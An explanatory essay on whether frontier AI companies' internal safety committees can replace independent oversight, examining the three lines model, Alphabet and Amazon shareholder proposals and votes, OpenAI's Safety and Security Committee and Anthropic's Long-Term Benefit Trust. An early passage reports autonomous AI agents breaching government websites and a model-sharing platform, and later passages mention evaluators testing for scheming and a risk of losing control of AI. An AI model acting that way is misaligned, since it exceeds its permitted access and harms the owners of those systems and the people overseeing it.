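# Claims that internal safety committees make independent AI oversight unnecessary

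## What internal safety bodies are and what independent oversight means

An internal safety body is a committee, council or team inside an AI company that reviews whether the company's models are safe to train, use and release. The companies at issue are frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. When legislators, investors or journalists ask for outside oversight of these companies, a common reply is that internal safety bodies already provide the oversight needed.

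Independent oversight means checking by people the developer does not appoint and cannot dismiss or silence. Calls for it grew in 2026. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) links them to a wave of lawsuits over harm from chatbots, and to autonomous OpenAI agents breaching Australian government websites and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the paper, AI firms remain reluctant to give auditors access to their models.

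### Four kinds of internal body

A board safety committee is a group of directors who oversee safety on behalf of the whole board. One example is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), formed in May 2024. Some members may be independent directors, who are not executives and have no material tie to the company beyond the board seat. A board can usually replace the chief executive, and on paper its committee is the internal body closest to that power. But the committee is also the furthest removed from the company's day-to-day work. *The Three Lines Model*, a guide from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), notes that board members often meet only a few times a year and have other jobs.

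A responsibility council consists of executives and staff who advise on models and products or approve them. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council is an example. Its members are part of the management hierarchy.

An internal red team is a group of employees who attack a model before release to look for dangerous behaviour. The team produces evidence, but someone else usually decides what to do with it.

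Outsiders often misunderstand the term "internal audit" because it has two meanings, which Schuett (2023) distinguishes in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. Loosely, it means any audit a company does of itself. In corporate governance, it means a team outside the chain of management that reports to the board on whether the company's risk management works. The chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust that report. From public information up to 2024, Schuett saw no sign that frontier developers had set up such a team, but allowed that they might have done so privately or under another name.

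### One release, step by step

Suppose a frontier developer wants to release a new model in six weeks. The researchers who built the model test its capabilities at several points during training. They have strong reasons to want it released, and Schuett warns that people in this position may play down a worrying result without noticing. The red team then tests the finished model and finds that a certain style of prompt gets it to write working attack code for a common office router. They send a report to the head of safety.

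The responsibility council meets next. It has a two-page summary of the report, a proposed filter that blocks most of the prompts in question, and the launch calendar. It recommends release with the filter, and a senior executive makes the decision. The board safety committee learns about this at its next meeting, from slides the executives prepared. If its charter lets it delay a launch, it can do so then; otherwise, it can ask questions.

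Some months later, internal audit picks the launch as a sample case. Its staff read the full report and the emails, find that nobody attacked the model again after the filter was added, and tell the directors.

The developer pays everyone in this chain, and nobody outside it has heard of the router attack. This can happen even if everyone acts in good faith. The council may even have been right about the filter, but outsiders have no way to find out.

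### The three lines model

Banks and many other listed companies divide these roles using the three lines model. The IIA (2020) published the current version and updated it in September 2024. People in the first line make and deliver the product and manage the risks involved. Second-line specialists, in fields such as compliance and security, help, monitor and challenge them. Internal audit, the third line, examines the work of the other two and reports to the board, which sits above all three.

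*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies the scheme to an AI company. Research leads and product managers are the first line, and the risk, legal and compliance teams are the second. A red team could belong to either, depending on whom it reports to. A responsibility council looks like a second-line body as long as it only advises, but once it approves launches it is making management decisions. Even a council that only advises is not fully independent by the IIA's standard, which holds that second-line roles are "never fully independent from management, regardless of reporting lines and accountabilities".

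Several arrangements make internal audit more independent. The board, not the chief executive, hires and fires the head of audit. It also approves the audit plan and budget, and meets the head of audit without managers in the room. The auditors have access to any person, record or data set they need, and they stay out of decisions they may later have to examine. If the head of audit takes on a management duty, such as part of compliance, under the IIA's model the board gets assurance on that duty from a qualified third party.

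An outside auditor is not part of any of the three lines. According to the IIA, such auditors serve to satisfy lawmakers and regulators and to add to what the board and management learn from their own staff. Schuett describes them as "even more independent" than internal audit. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) go further in *Frontier AI Auditing* and judge that internal audit alone is not independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance.

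It is unclear how well the three lines model works. In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75 percent said their organisation followed it, but Schuett's 2022 article found no high-quality study of whether the three lines together reduce risk. There is some evidence for internal audit alone, including a survey of 37 multinational companies in Germany, in which managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited units. However, the sample was small, and the survey measured perceptions of risk rather than risk itself. Critics of the model add that second-line staff may see only what the first line chooses to show them, without realising it.

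Schuett nonetheless makes a good case for internal audit. Outside auditors may lack context, companies withhold sensitive research from them, and a typical external audit covers a single point in time. Schuett concludes that AI companies need both, with external audit complementing internal audit. This case for having an internal body does not support the claim that an internal body is enough.

### Testing a model, auditing a company, regulating it

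An external evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a model or reviews a developer's safety claims. Examples include METR, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, and Apollo Research, which looks for scheming and deception. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, accepts that outside evaluators can confirm a company's findings or supply expertise the company lacks. Testing a model shows how it behaves under certain conditions, but not whether a thief could copy it from the company's servers or whether any executive read the results. Limited access also restricts what evaluators can test. Brundage and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, most evaluators could only send a model prompts and read the replies, as any customer can.

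In a third-party audit, outsiders examine a company's controls against a stated standard and write an opinion. The result depends heavily on which standard they use. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) distinguishes a compliance review, which checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, from an adequacy review, which checks whether the framework and its application are good enough for the risks. A developer with an undemanding framework could pass a compliance review but fail an adequacy review.

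Good paperwork does not prove that the controls work. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) cite the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax. The company had risk registers and written procedures for handling incidents, but it had left known software flaws unpatched, and attackers got in through them. Gomez and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the model, the technical systems around it and the people who make the decisions, because good results at one level can hide a failure at another.

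A regulator can compel a company to cooperate, while evaluators and auditors see only what a contract or the company's goodwill allows. From August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request information, demand access to a model or have it recalled, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A court can also compel a company, but only once somebody sues, which is usually after the harm has happened.

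In the imagined release, an evaluator with a week's access might find or miss the router attack. An auditor with access to the records would notice that nobody had tested the filter. A regulator could order the company to hand over the red team's report. A court might see the same report three years later, in a case brought by the owner of a hacked router.

Brundage and colleagues would leave most auditing to private firms, because governments struggle to hire and keep the necessary experts and to move as fast as the industry. They still want public authorities to set minimum rules for auditors and punish negligent ones.

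### Independence comes in parts

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, counts a person or organisation as "independent external" only if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and is free from the developer's control in reaching conclusions. That is a yes-or-no definition. For judging a real body it helps to ask about each part separately:

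- Appointment and removal: who chooses the reviewers, and who can get rid of them?
- Pay: whose money do they live on, and could an unwelcome finding cost them the next contract?
- Power: can they stop anything, or only advise?
- Information: do they see the raw evidence or a summary, and who picks what they see?
- Freedom to publish: can they tell the public what they found without asking permission?

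The internal audit team in the imagined release does very well on information because it could read every email about the launch, but it does badly on publication because its findings go only to the directors. A university laboratory that tests the same model through the public website can publish whatever it likes, but it has very little access to the model's internal workings.

The same split appears among government institutes. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines a 2025 exercise in which several countries' AI safety institutes tested AI agents together. Kenyan staff wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, translated test data into Kiswahili and are listed as co-authors of the results. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and no document shows Kenya running a model itself. Across twelve African evaluation projects, Adan and colleagues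 found that evaluators who controlled a test's design but not the computers, funding and model access it required had at most partial independence.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade an audit's independence on three measures. The first is who controls the auditor. People who review their own work get a 0, and a second team in the same reporting line gets a 1. An outside firm that the audited company pays gets a 2, which is where they place most third-party algorithmic audits. A 3 requires that someone other than the company appoint and pay the auditor, and that the auditor have enforceable rights of access. The other two measures, graded in the same way, are how much technology the auditor shares with the system under audit and whether the company could have altered the evidence. The whole audit gets the lowest of the three grades.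 This rule is severe, but it stops a company from using an impressive outside name to make up for records that it could have edited.

Their work on shared technology also bears on companies that answer criticism by listing several internal bodies. Suppose two reviewers each miss a given flaw with probability p, and the correlation between their misses is ρ. The chance that both miss it is p² + ρp(1 − p). If p is 20 percent, both miss the flaw 4 percent of the time when their misses are uncorrelated, 12 percent when the correlation is 0.5, and 20 percent when it is 1, in which case the second reviewer adds nothing. A group of n reviewers is worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, five reviewers are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and no number of reviewers is worth more than 2.

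Ghanem and Al-Bander are writing about AI auditors that run on the same underlying model as the system they check, but the same arithmetic applies to human reviewers. A council, a board committee and an outside adviser who all read the same two-page summary will tend to miss whatever it left out. Nobody knows how correlated reviewers' errors are in a real company.

### The order of the checks

Someone who has to judge a developer's claim about its internal bodies can work through it in this order:

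1. What exactly does the company say its internal bodies do, and which outside check does it say they replace?
2. Who sits on the body, and who can remove them?
3. Can the body stop a release?
4. What does the body learn, and from whom?
5. How do the company's own findings compare with what outsiders found?
6. Are those outsiders independent of the company themselves?
7. What do laws and agreements require beyond internal committees, among them the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026?

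## State the company's claim precisely

AI companies call particular proposals for independent oversight unnecessary, but they rarely say this about independent oversight in general, which is a claim readers infer. A fair reading of a company's answer therefore starts with what its critics asked for, who would have done the checking, and what reason the company gave for refusing.

Proxy statements, the documents that listed companies send to shareholders before an annual meeting, are a good record of such exchanges. An investor can submit a shareholder proposal, a resolution for the meeting to vote on, and the board prints its reply underneath. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Amazon, which trains its own models and sells access to other developers' models, have both replied to proposals on AI. The boards write these replies for investors, and a company that opposes a bill in a state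 legislature may argue on other grounds, such as a conflict with federal law. Its opposition to the bill doesn't by itself show that it has made a claim about committees.

### Alphabet's replies in 2026

Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) contains three proposals on AI oversight, numbered 12 to 14, and the board opposed all of them.

The Shareholder Association for Research and Education (SHARE), a Canadian investor group, submitted Proposal 12 on behalf of the pension plan of the United Church of Canada. SHARE wanted the board to amend the Audit Committee's charter, which sets out the committee's duties, to cover AI and the risks AI poses to human rights. The board replied that its approach to AI governance "renders this proposal unnecessary". It wrote that the full board already oversees AI and discusses it "regularly and extensively",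 that a newer Risk and Compliance Committee helps with AI risks "as needed", and that broad charters let committees be "nimble and flexible". The board did not say how often it had discussed AI risk or give an example of a decision that those discussions had changed.

Vancity Investment Management's proposal 13 asked Alphabet's board to commission a third-party assessment of what more the company could do about false information from its AI. Vancity cited tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, in which Google's Gemini repeated false claims nearly 17 percent of the time. The board responded by listing Google's own AI Principles, filters, watermarks, and more than 350 exercises that an internal red team completed in 2025. It also named a set of factuality tests that Google uses, but it did not give Gemini's score or address NewsGuard's figure. The board concluded that an outside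 assessment was "unnecessary and would not offer additional benefit to our shareholders".

In proposal 14, the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative advocacy group, asked for a yearly report on the risks of improperly using other people's data to build AI. The board replied that Google keeps an "auditable" record of all its models and where their data came from. An auditor would want to see such a record, but the board did not say whether anyone outside Google had examined it.

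Of these three proposals, only Vancity's called for an outsider to check anything. SHARE wanted to give a duty to a committee of Alphabet's own directors, and the National Legal and Policy Center wanted Alphabet to write the report itself. Alphabet's reply to SHARE is therefore not proof that the company rejects independent oversight.

Even in its reply to Vancity, Alphabet's board mentioned outside testing and partnerships with independent evaluators, including Apollo Research, as well as internal checks. Alphabet's position is that Google's own reviews and the outside evaluators Google has already chosen make one further assessment unnecessary. That is easier to defend than a claim that outsiders have nothing to add. Vancity's assessor would not have been fully independent either, since Alphabet's board would have hired them.

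### Where Alphabet's new committee came from

In his letter to shareholders, Alphabet's chair, John Hennessy, presents the Risk and Compliance Committee, created in October 2025, as a sign of the board's "commitment to robust oversight". SHARE's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2026), a letter urging other investors to support proposal 12, traces the committee to a lawsuit settlement. Shareholders had sued Alphabet's directors on the company's behalf for allegedly allowing "systematic anticompetitive behavior" in advertising, search and the Google Play app store. To settle the case in 2025, Alphabet agreed to spend $500 million over ten years and to rebuild its compliance structure. The settlement required it to divide oversight of regulatory risk and compliance between the Audit Committee and a separate risk committee.

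The new committee therefore came out of an antitrust dispute. It could still be useful for AI, but its origin weakens the suggestion that the board designed it with AI in mind. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*, an analysis on the financial data site sec-api.io, instead credits proposal 12 with prompting the company to create the committee. The dates make this unlikely, because the proposal includes a complaint about charter changes that Alphabet made in the same month.

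SHARE objects mainly to those changes. In 2020 Alphabet added oversight of civil and human rights to the Audit Committee's charter, and in October 2025 it removed that wording. The board says general wording leaves committees free to deal with new risks as they arise. SHARE accepts that this was the intention but argues that when the full board and three committees share a duty, nobody in particular is accountable for it. It also notes that the board's reply was Alphabet's first explanation since the restructuring of who oversees AI. Investors got that explanation only because someone filed a proposal, which the board called unnecessary.

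It is also unclear how many layers the new structure adds. According to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), the Audit Committee and the Risk and Compliance Committee have the same three members and the same chair, Roger Ferguson. Another member, Robin Washington, also chairs the compensation committee, the third committee that the board named in its reply. The Risk and Compliance Committee, which had existed for less than three months by the end of 2025, met once that year, while the Audit Committee met thirteen times.

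SHARE supports its case with a 2026 survey by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote. Glass Lewis found that 63 percent of the large American companies in the S&P 100 had given AI oversight to a specific committee. Almost half of the American investors who responded wanted that oversight written into a charter or similar document. This is decent evidence of what has become normal, but not of whether companies with such charters have safer products.

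### Amazon's replies

In 2024 the AFL-CIO Equity Index Funds, which are linked to the American trade union federation, asked Amazon to create a new committee of independent directors for the human rights risks of AI. The committee could have met employees and customers and hired its own experts. Amazon replied in its 2024 proxy statement that the committee would be "redundant and inefficient". It said one committee already handled human rights, another the workforce, and the Audit Committee risk assessment, and that any of them could call in employees or advisers. The board thought it better for each committee to deal with AI in its own field because AI was spreading into everything Amazon did.

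This is a reasonable argument about how to organise a board. A single AI committee could duplicate work on privacy, hiring and product safety that other directors know better. But like Alphabet's reply to SHARE, it compares one internal arrangement with another. Amazon added that none of its peers had a board committee "dedicated solely" to AI risks. That claim is compatible with Glass Lewis's later figure, which counts any committee with AI among its duties.

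Another part of the same proxy statement comes much closer to the claim about independent oversight. For the sixth year in a row, shareholders asked for an independent study of whether Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition service, endangered privacy and civil rights. Amazon answered that a board committee had "specifically reviewed" the service and that the company had never received "a single verified report" of the kind of misuse the investors feared. Amazon had also stopped letting police use the face comparison feature in criminal investigations.

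The figure of zero verified reports is weaker evidence than it looks, because Amazon runs the website and email address for reporting abuse and its own staff review the reports. Someone the police wrongly matched might never learn that Rekognition was involved. Amazon did cite one outside evaluation, in which the responsible-AI company Credo AI found that the service performed well across demographic groups. But Credo AI used high-quality pictures with good lighting, no blur and nothing covering the face. A study of how customers use the service might well have included worse pictures.

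Amazon rejected a study that its own shareholders would have initiated, but it does not oppose outside rules on principle. In the same reply, it called on governments to regulate facial recognition.

In 2025 investors instead asked Amazon to publish an independent, third-party assessment of whether its board and committees were equipped to oversee the human rights risks of AI. This request matters because in 2024 the board had cited those same committees as the reason nothing more was necessary. The board and Glass Lewis (2025) both recommended voting against it.

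By 2026 the general argument was more about cost. In Amazon's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), the board writes that in many cases it has already addressed the concerns behind a proposal, and that in "the vast majority of cases" the costs significantly outweigh the benefits. The board mentions the "countless hours" that directors and staff spend on proposals, but does not estimate what carrying out any proposal would cost.

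A company can also keep a proposal off the ballot on the ground that it already does what investors want. Amazon received 13 proposals for its 2026 meeting. Investors withdrew two and Amazon excluded seven, which left four. One of the seven requested a report on human rights standards, and Amazon excluded it on the ground that material on its website had already "substantially implemented" it. In earlier years, Amazon would have asked the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, to agree, but the staff had announced that for 2026, with limited exceptions, they would not rule on such questions. PRI's *Report on the alignment of sale and deployment of artificial intelligence*, an entry in an investor network's database, records another proposal that failed to reach the ballot, which asked Amazon to report whether its AI sales matched its own responsible-AI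 policy.

Some investors now want a new body instead of reports. United for Respect (2026), which campaigns for retail workers, drafted a resolution for the floor of Amazon's 2026 meeting that called for an independent advisory council on AI and automation. Most of its members would be hourly warehouse staff and other frontline workers, who would know a great deal about scheduling and disciplinary software that directors do not. But Amazon would establish and maintain the council, so its independence would depend on who chose the members and whether Amazon could remove them.

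### What the votes show

All these proposals lost when they came to a vote. Companies can cite such defeats as a sign that investors trust the existing arrangements, but Alphabet's share structure makes its raw percentages misleading.

On the record date for its 2026 meeting, Alphabet had 5.82 billion Class A shares with one vote each, 0.836 billion Class B shares with ten votes each, and a third class with no votes. Class B had 8.36 billion of the 14.18 billion votes, or 58.9 percent. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, alone controlled 52.7 percent of all votes. If every Class A share but no Class B share had backed proposal 12, it would have failed with 41.1 percent.

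*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* takes its totals from the Form 8-K, a notice of important events, that Alphabet filed with the SEC on June 11, 2026. Proposal 12 received 461 million votes, or 3.73 percent of those cast. Alphabet does not publish results by share class, so estimates of how outside shareholders voted rely on an assumption, usually that all Class B shares voted with the board.

If every share had voted, 3.73 percent of the total would equal about 9 percent of Class A (3.73 / 0.411). But 1.23 billion votes were absent, and brokers could not cast another 0.58 billion because their clients had given no instructions. If these were all Class A votes, 4.01 billion Class A votes remained, and 461 million is 11.5 percent of that.

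| Alphabet proposal, 2026 | Reported support | Share of Class A if all shares had voted | Share of Class A votes actually cast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12: AI oversight in a committee charter | 3.73% | 9% | 11.5% |
| 13: outside assessment on misinformation | 9.26% | 23% | 28.6% |
| 14: report on AI data use | 12.21% | 30% | 37.6% |
| 7: one vote for every share | 31.10% | 76% | 95.9% |

The last column is the best estimate of outside opinion. Support for an outside assessment was about three times as high as the official result suggests, but most outside shareholders who voted still opposed it. Almost all of them voted against the board on equal voting rights, so they were not simply following its lead.

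Amazon has no shares that carry ten votes each, so its figures need less adjustment. Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2025) records 791 million votes for the assessment of its board's AI oversight and 6.91 billion against. Support was therefore 10.27 percent, the figure in PRI's *Human Rights Impact of AI Deployment at AMAZON.COM, INC*, or 10.2 percent if abstentions are counted. At the same meeting, a request for a report on AI data use received 10.8 percent. The proposed Rekognition study had received 37.4 percent in 2023, according to the investor who proposed it. Shareholders may be more willing to ask about a product they have read about than about the structure of a board.

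Shareholders can also vote against a proposal without accepting the board's reasons. An investor might want outside audits of AI but think proposal 13 was too vague, since Vancity did not name a standard for the assessor to apply. Shareholders also vote on what is good for the company. Alphabet's board wrote that the assessment would bring no benefit "to our shareholders", which leaves open whether it would benefit people who use Gemini but own no shares, whose interests a legislator also has to consider.

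### Three versions of the claim

The replies mix three different arguments, and a company can slide from one to another when challenged.

The strongest version is that outside checks add nothing. Alphabet's answer to Vancity comes close to this. For it to be true, four premises have to hold:

- The internal body examines the same question that the outsider would.
- Its evidence is at least as good as the outsider's would be.
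- It reports and acts on bad results, even when they delay a product or embarrass an executive.
- People outside the company have good grounds to believe all of this.

The fourth premise is the hardest to meet. Even if a company's committee is excellent and an outside assessor finds nothing to correct, the assessment gives the public a reason to trust the committee that they did not have before. Companies accept this in accounting. Amazon's Audit Committee consists solely of independent directors, and the company also paid the accounting firm Ernst & Young $59.3 million in 2025, mostly for audit work. In its report, the committee says its functions are "not intended to duplicate or to certify" the work of management and the outside auditor.

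The first three premises are also demanding. An outside reviewer adds nothing to detection only if the insiders miss no flaws, or if the outsider misses every flaw they miss. An outsider who shares only some of the insiders' blind spots will still catch some of what they missed.

A more modest version of the claim is that outside checks are premature or too expensive. Amazon makes at least the cost argument in its 2026 proxy statement. To support this version, a company needs to estimate the cost of the check and the harm it would prevent, and give a reason to think that waiting is safe. A company that calls outside checks premature should also be able to say what would make the time right, since otherwise it could repeat the objection every year.

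Rough numbers can test the cost argument. If an assessment costs $5 million and lowers the chance of a large legal settlement by half a percentage point, it pays for itself when the settlement would exceed $1 billion. Settlements can be that large. In 2025 Google agreed to pay Texas $1.375 billion over data privacy. Nobody knows whether an AI assessment would lower the risk by that much, and the calculation leaves out harm to users that never reaches a court. But a company that calls an assessment too expensive should have done a calculation like this, and it could publish the result.

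The third version of the claim is that internal checks should come first. Alphabet's board wrote that good risk management "starts at the operational level", which is hard to dispute. The engineers who build a filter are in the best position to repair it, and an outside auditor needs the company's own test records to examine. The only premises are that internal checks find most problems earlier and that outsiders can build on them. Schuett's case for internal audit rests on similar ideas. Neither premise counts against outside oversight, and OpenAI promised outside testing in September 2024 while giving its board safety committee a larger role. A company that can defend only this version has justified having a committee, but not refusing an outside auditor.

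### The best case for the companies

Speed is one advantage of internal teams. If a red team discovers on Friday that a prompt defeats a filter, engineers may have a repair ready by Monday, while an outside assessor might still be negotiating a contract. Requiring an outsider to approve every repair would make products less safe, but none of the investors at Alphabet or Amazon asked for that. Vancity wanted a study and a summary for shareholders, neither of which would have delayed repairs.

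Companies also have secrets worth protecting. A detailed account of how to defeat a safeguard could help criminals, and a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, could help competitors. This is a good reason to limit what an assessor can take away or publish, but not to refuse an assessment altogether. Vancity's proposal allowed Alphabet to leave out proprietary and privileged information, and the 2025 proposal at Amazon had a similar exception. Alphabet and Amazon already let outside accountants examine confidential records every year.

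The argument that auditing standards are young is stronger. Without an agreed standard, an assessor may produce a report that is expensive and vague, or one that praises the company for passing an easy test. The Credo AI evaluation of Rekognition shows how much the result depends on the choice of test pictures. However, internal committees do not have a mature standard either, and outsiders usually cannot see which standard they apply. A company can also rewrite its own standard between reviews. SHARE points out that in 2025 Google removed from its AI Principles a commitment not to pursue technologies likely to cause overall harm, including some weapons and surveillance tools. Alphabet's board cited those principles as the foundation of its approach in its reply to Vancity.

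There are also cases where an extra audit would duplicate an existing one. In 2024 Amazon opposed an independent audit of working conditions in its warehouses, partly because, it argued, federal and state inspectors already visited them and looked at more than a private auditor would. Whatever Amazon's safety record, that is the right kind of argument, because Amazon does not control those inspections. In its reply on the AI committee, however, Amazon cited its own directors and policies, and voluntary commitments and forums it had joined.

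The companies' best argument is that insiders know more. Google's staff have the training data, the failed experiments and the complaints from users, and they can run hundreds of tests in a year. An outsider who arrives for two weeks will miss things the staff would notice. But much of this gap exists because developers decide what outsiders may see, so a company that withholds access cannot reasonably dismiss outsiders for knowing too little.

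Knowledge also doesn't guarantee independence. In its reply to SHARE, Alphabet's board claimed "unmatched expertise" and mentioned the co-founders and the chief executive first. They may well understand the technology better than the other directors, but they also have more to lose from a delayed launch.

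## Check who sits on the body and who can remove them

OpenAI has publicly overhauled the membership of its Safety and Security Committee several times since 2024. Most of the original members were insiders, the kind of people whose expertise Alphabet's board praised.

### The first committee, May 2024

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Jan Leike led the company's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. Both left in May 2024. Morris (2024) reported in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* that Leike accused the company of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research. On May 28, the board announced the Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

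OpenAI (2024) named four directors to lead the committee: Bret Taylor, who chaired both the board and the committee; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The other five members were OpenAI's chief scientist and its heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security. Six of the nine members, including Altman, therefore worked for the company. Paul Nakasone, a retired army general, joined in June, which made it six of ten.

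The committee's first task was to evaluate OpenAI's processes and safeguards over 90 days. Half of its members were employees who ran many of those safeguards and worked for Altman, the chief executive. If one of them thought he was rushing a model, they would have had to argue this in front of him, and the committee could only make recommendations to a board that included him.

This mix of members was sensible for a working group, because a head of security knows where the defences are weak, and a review without such people would have taken longer and missed more. But the committee provided poor oversight because so many members were reviewing their own work. It would score at or near the bottom of Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale for that reason.

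### What the September 2024 reform changed

OpenAI published the outcome of the review on September 16, 2024, in *An update on our safety & security practices*. The company adopted the committee's recommendations in five areas: independent governance, security, transparency, work with outside organisations, and a single safety framework for model launches.

The governance recommendation made it a committee of directors only, led by Zico Kolter, who headed the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed on. The five employees, Taylor and Altman were no longer listed as members. OpenAI did not mention Altman's departure, but Morris (2024) reported it the next day in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*. The committee also gained authority to delay a release.

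A committee with an insider majority proposed one with no insiders, and OpenAI accepted the proposal within four months of creating the first committee. That counts in the company's favour, because no law had forced it to act. Outsiders can't tell whether it would have done the same without the resignations and the bad press.

OpenAI promised outside testing in the same announcement. It said it would "explore more opportunities for independent testing", was working on new collaborations with third-party safety organisations, and had signed agreements with the American and British AI safety institutes. OpenAI evidently did not think in 2024 that a more independent committee made outsiders unnecessary. The promise was loose, however. It took until November 2026 for OpenAI to announce, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, a pilot in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire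 would examine its models and safeguards from inside.

The reform completely solved one problem, because executives could no longer judge their own decisions as committee members and no member depended on the chief executive for a salary.

But all four members still sat on OpenAI's board. Directors approve budgets, financing and strategy. If a director votes in the spring for a plan that needs a new model by autumn, and then reviews whether that model is safe, they are partly reviewing the consequences of their own vote. The board could also replace the committee's members, and Altman kept his seat on the board. OpenAI announced no fixed terms for members and no limits on removing them.

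OpenAI's history suggests that formal rules don't fully determine who can remove a body's members. On November 17, 2023, the board dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. Caputo (2024) recounts in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* that Altman was back within days and the board was being replaced. Because the board governed a nonprofit, no shareholder could vote the directors out. But all those who had voted for the dismissal, except D'Angelo, left because most of the staff threatened to quit and investors wanted Altman back. Anyone assessing a committee should therefore also ask who could force its members out without the formal power to remove them.

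### The committee up to December 2026

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025 after a year of reviews by the attorneys general of California and Delaware. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, now controls the business, OpenAI Group PBC. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a committee of the Foundation's board, and its members no longer need to be directors of the company that sells the models.

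The distance this creates depends on how much the two boards overlap, and Taylor chairs both. The arrangement could also change. One observer quoted in Fortune (2026) said that if OpenAI's structure hurts its valuation when it goes public, they would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement.

Kolter still chaired the SSC in September 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join the committee and the Foundation's board. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on keeping advanced AI under human control. He attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer, so he can hear the directors' plans without having approved them. His role is more separate from the company's board than committee members' roles were in 2024.

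He led the company's alignment research from 2017 to 2021. He also advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government body that evaluates frontier models. To avoid a conflict of interest, he recuses himself there from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations. He is right to do so, but it means the government's evaluators lose the help of an unusually experienced colleague.

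Christiano, who sits on the committee, writes in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the world should judge all AI developers "by externally verifiable behavior and results", and that his decision to join neither endorses nor criticises OpenAI's safety practices. He believes the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He roughly estimates that risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three years.

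This undercuts any argument that the SSC's membership makes outside checks unnecessary. Christiano doesn't say who should do the verifying, and a developer could partly meet his standard by publishing evidence about its risks and safeguards, which he also recommends. But good judgement exercised in private does not meet it, however well qualified the committee's members are.

### Anthropic's trustees and the directors they elect

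Anthropic lets people outside its management choose most of its directors. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has seats for five trustees, holds a special class of stock that carries no right to profits but lets the trustees elect and remove four of the company's seven directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that under the original plan, the share of directors the trustees elect would grow in steps from one in five to a majority.

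Anthropic says in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that its board chose the first five trustees, including Christiano, after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. According to Anthropic, they hold no equity, take no share of the profits and are paid only for their time. An update to *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, records that Jason Matheny left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with the policy work of his employer, the RAND Corporation, and that Christiano left in April 2024 for a government job. By July 2026 the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, was the only one of the board's original five choices still serving. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Stubbs joined that October.

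Management still has some influence over who becomes a trustee. The trustees consult the company about candidates, and *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) notes that they must also give advance notice to the board's nominating committee. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on that committee. The stock exchange Nasdaq normally wants only independent directors there, but it exempts companies that a single holder controls. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because the trust controls its board. The trust is meant to check management, but its control of the board is what allows a manager to sit on the committee that gets advance notice of new trustees. This is a flaw in the design but not a fatal one, because notice and consultation are weaker than a veto.

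The short terms matter more, because a trustee needs colleagues' votes every year to stay. This makes it easy to replace someone who has lost interest, but also to drop a lone dissenter without giving a reason.

People outside the trust have few ways to defend it. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that nobody could know whether the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked, because the details were secret. Anthropic filed the trust agreement in October 2026, when it applied to sell shares to the public. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, found that outside investors can sue to enforce the agreement only if they have held at least 10 percent of the relevant voting power for a year and keep it throughout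 the case. The trustees, the company and the founders' holding company have separate rights to enforce it.

Very few investors could reach that threshold, even as a group. Reuters gave Anthropic's expected value as $1.5 trillion, and Amazon and Google together own 28 percent of the stock in shares without ordinary votes. Ten percent of the remaining 72 percent would be worth about $108 billion. The true figure is a little lower because other suppliers also hold non-voting shares. A member of the public who owns no shares is not on this list.

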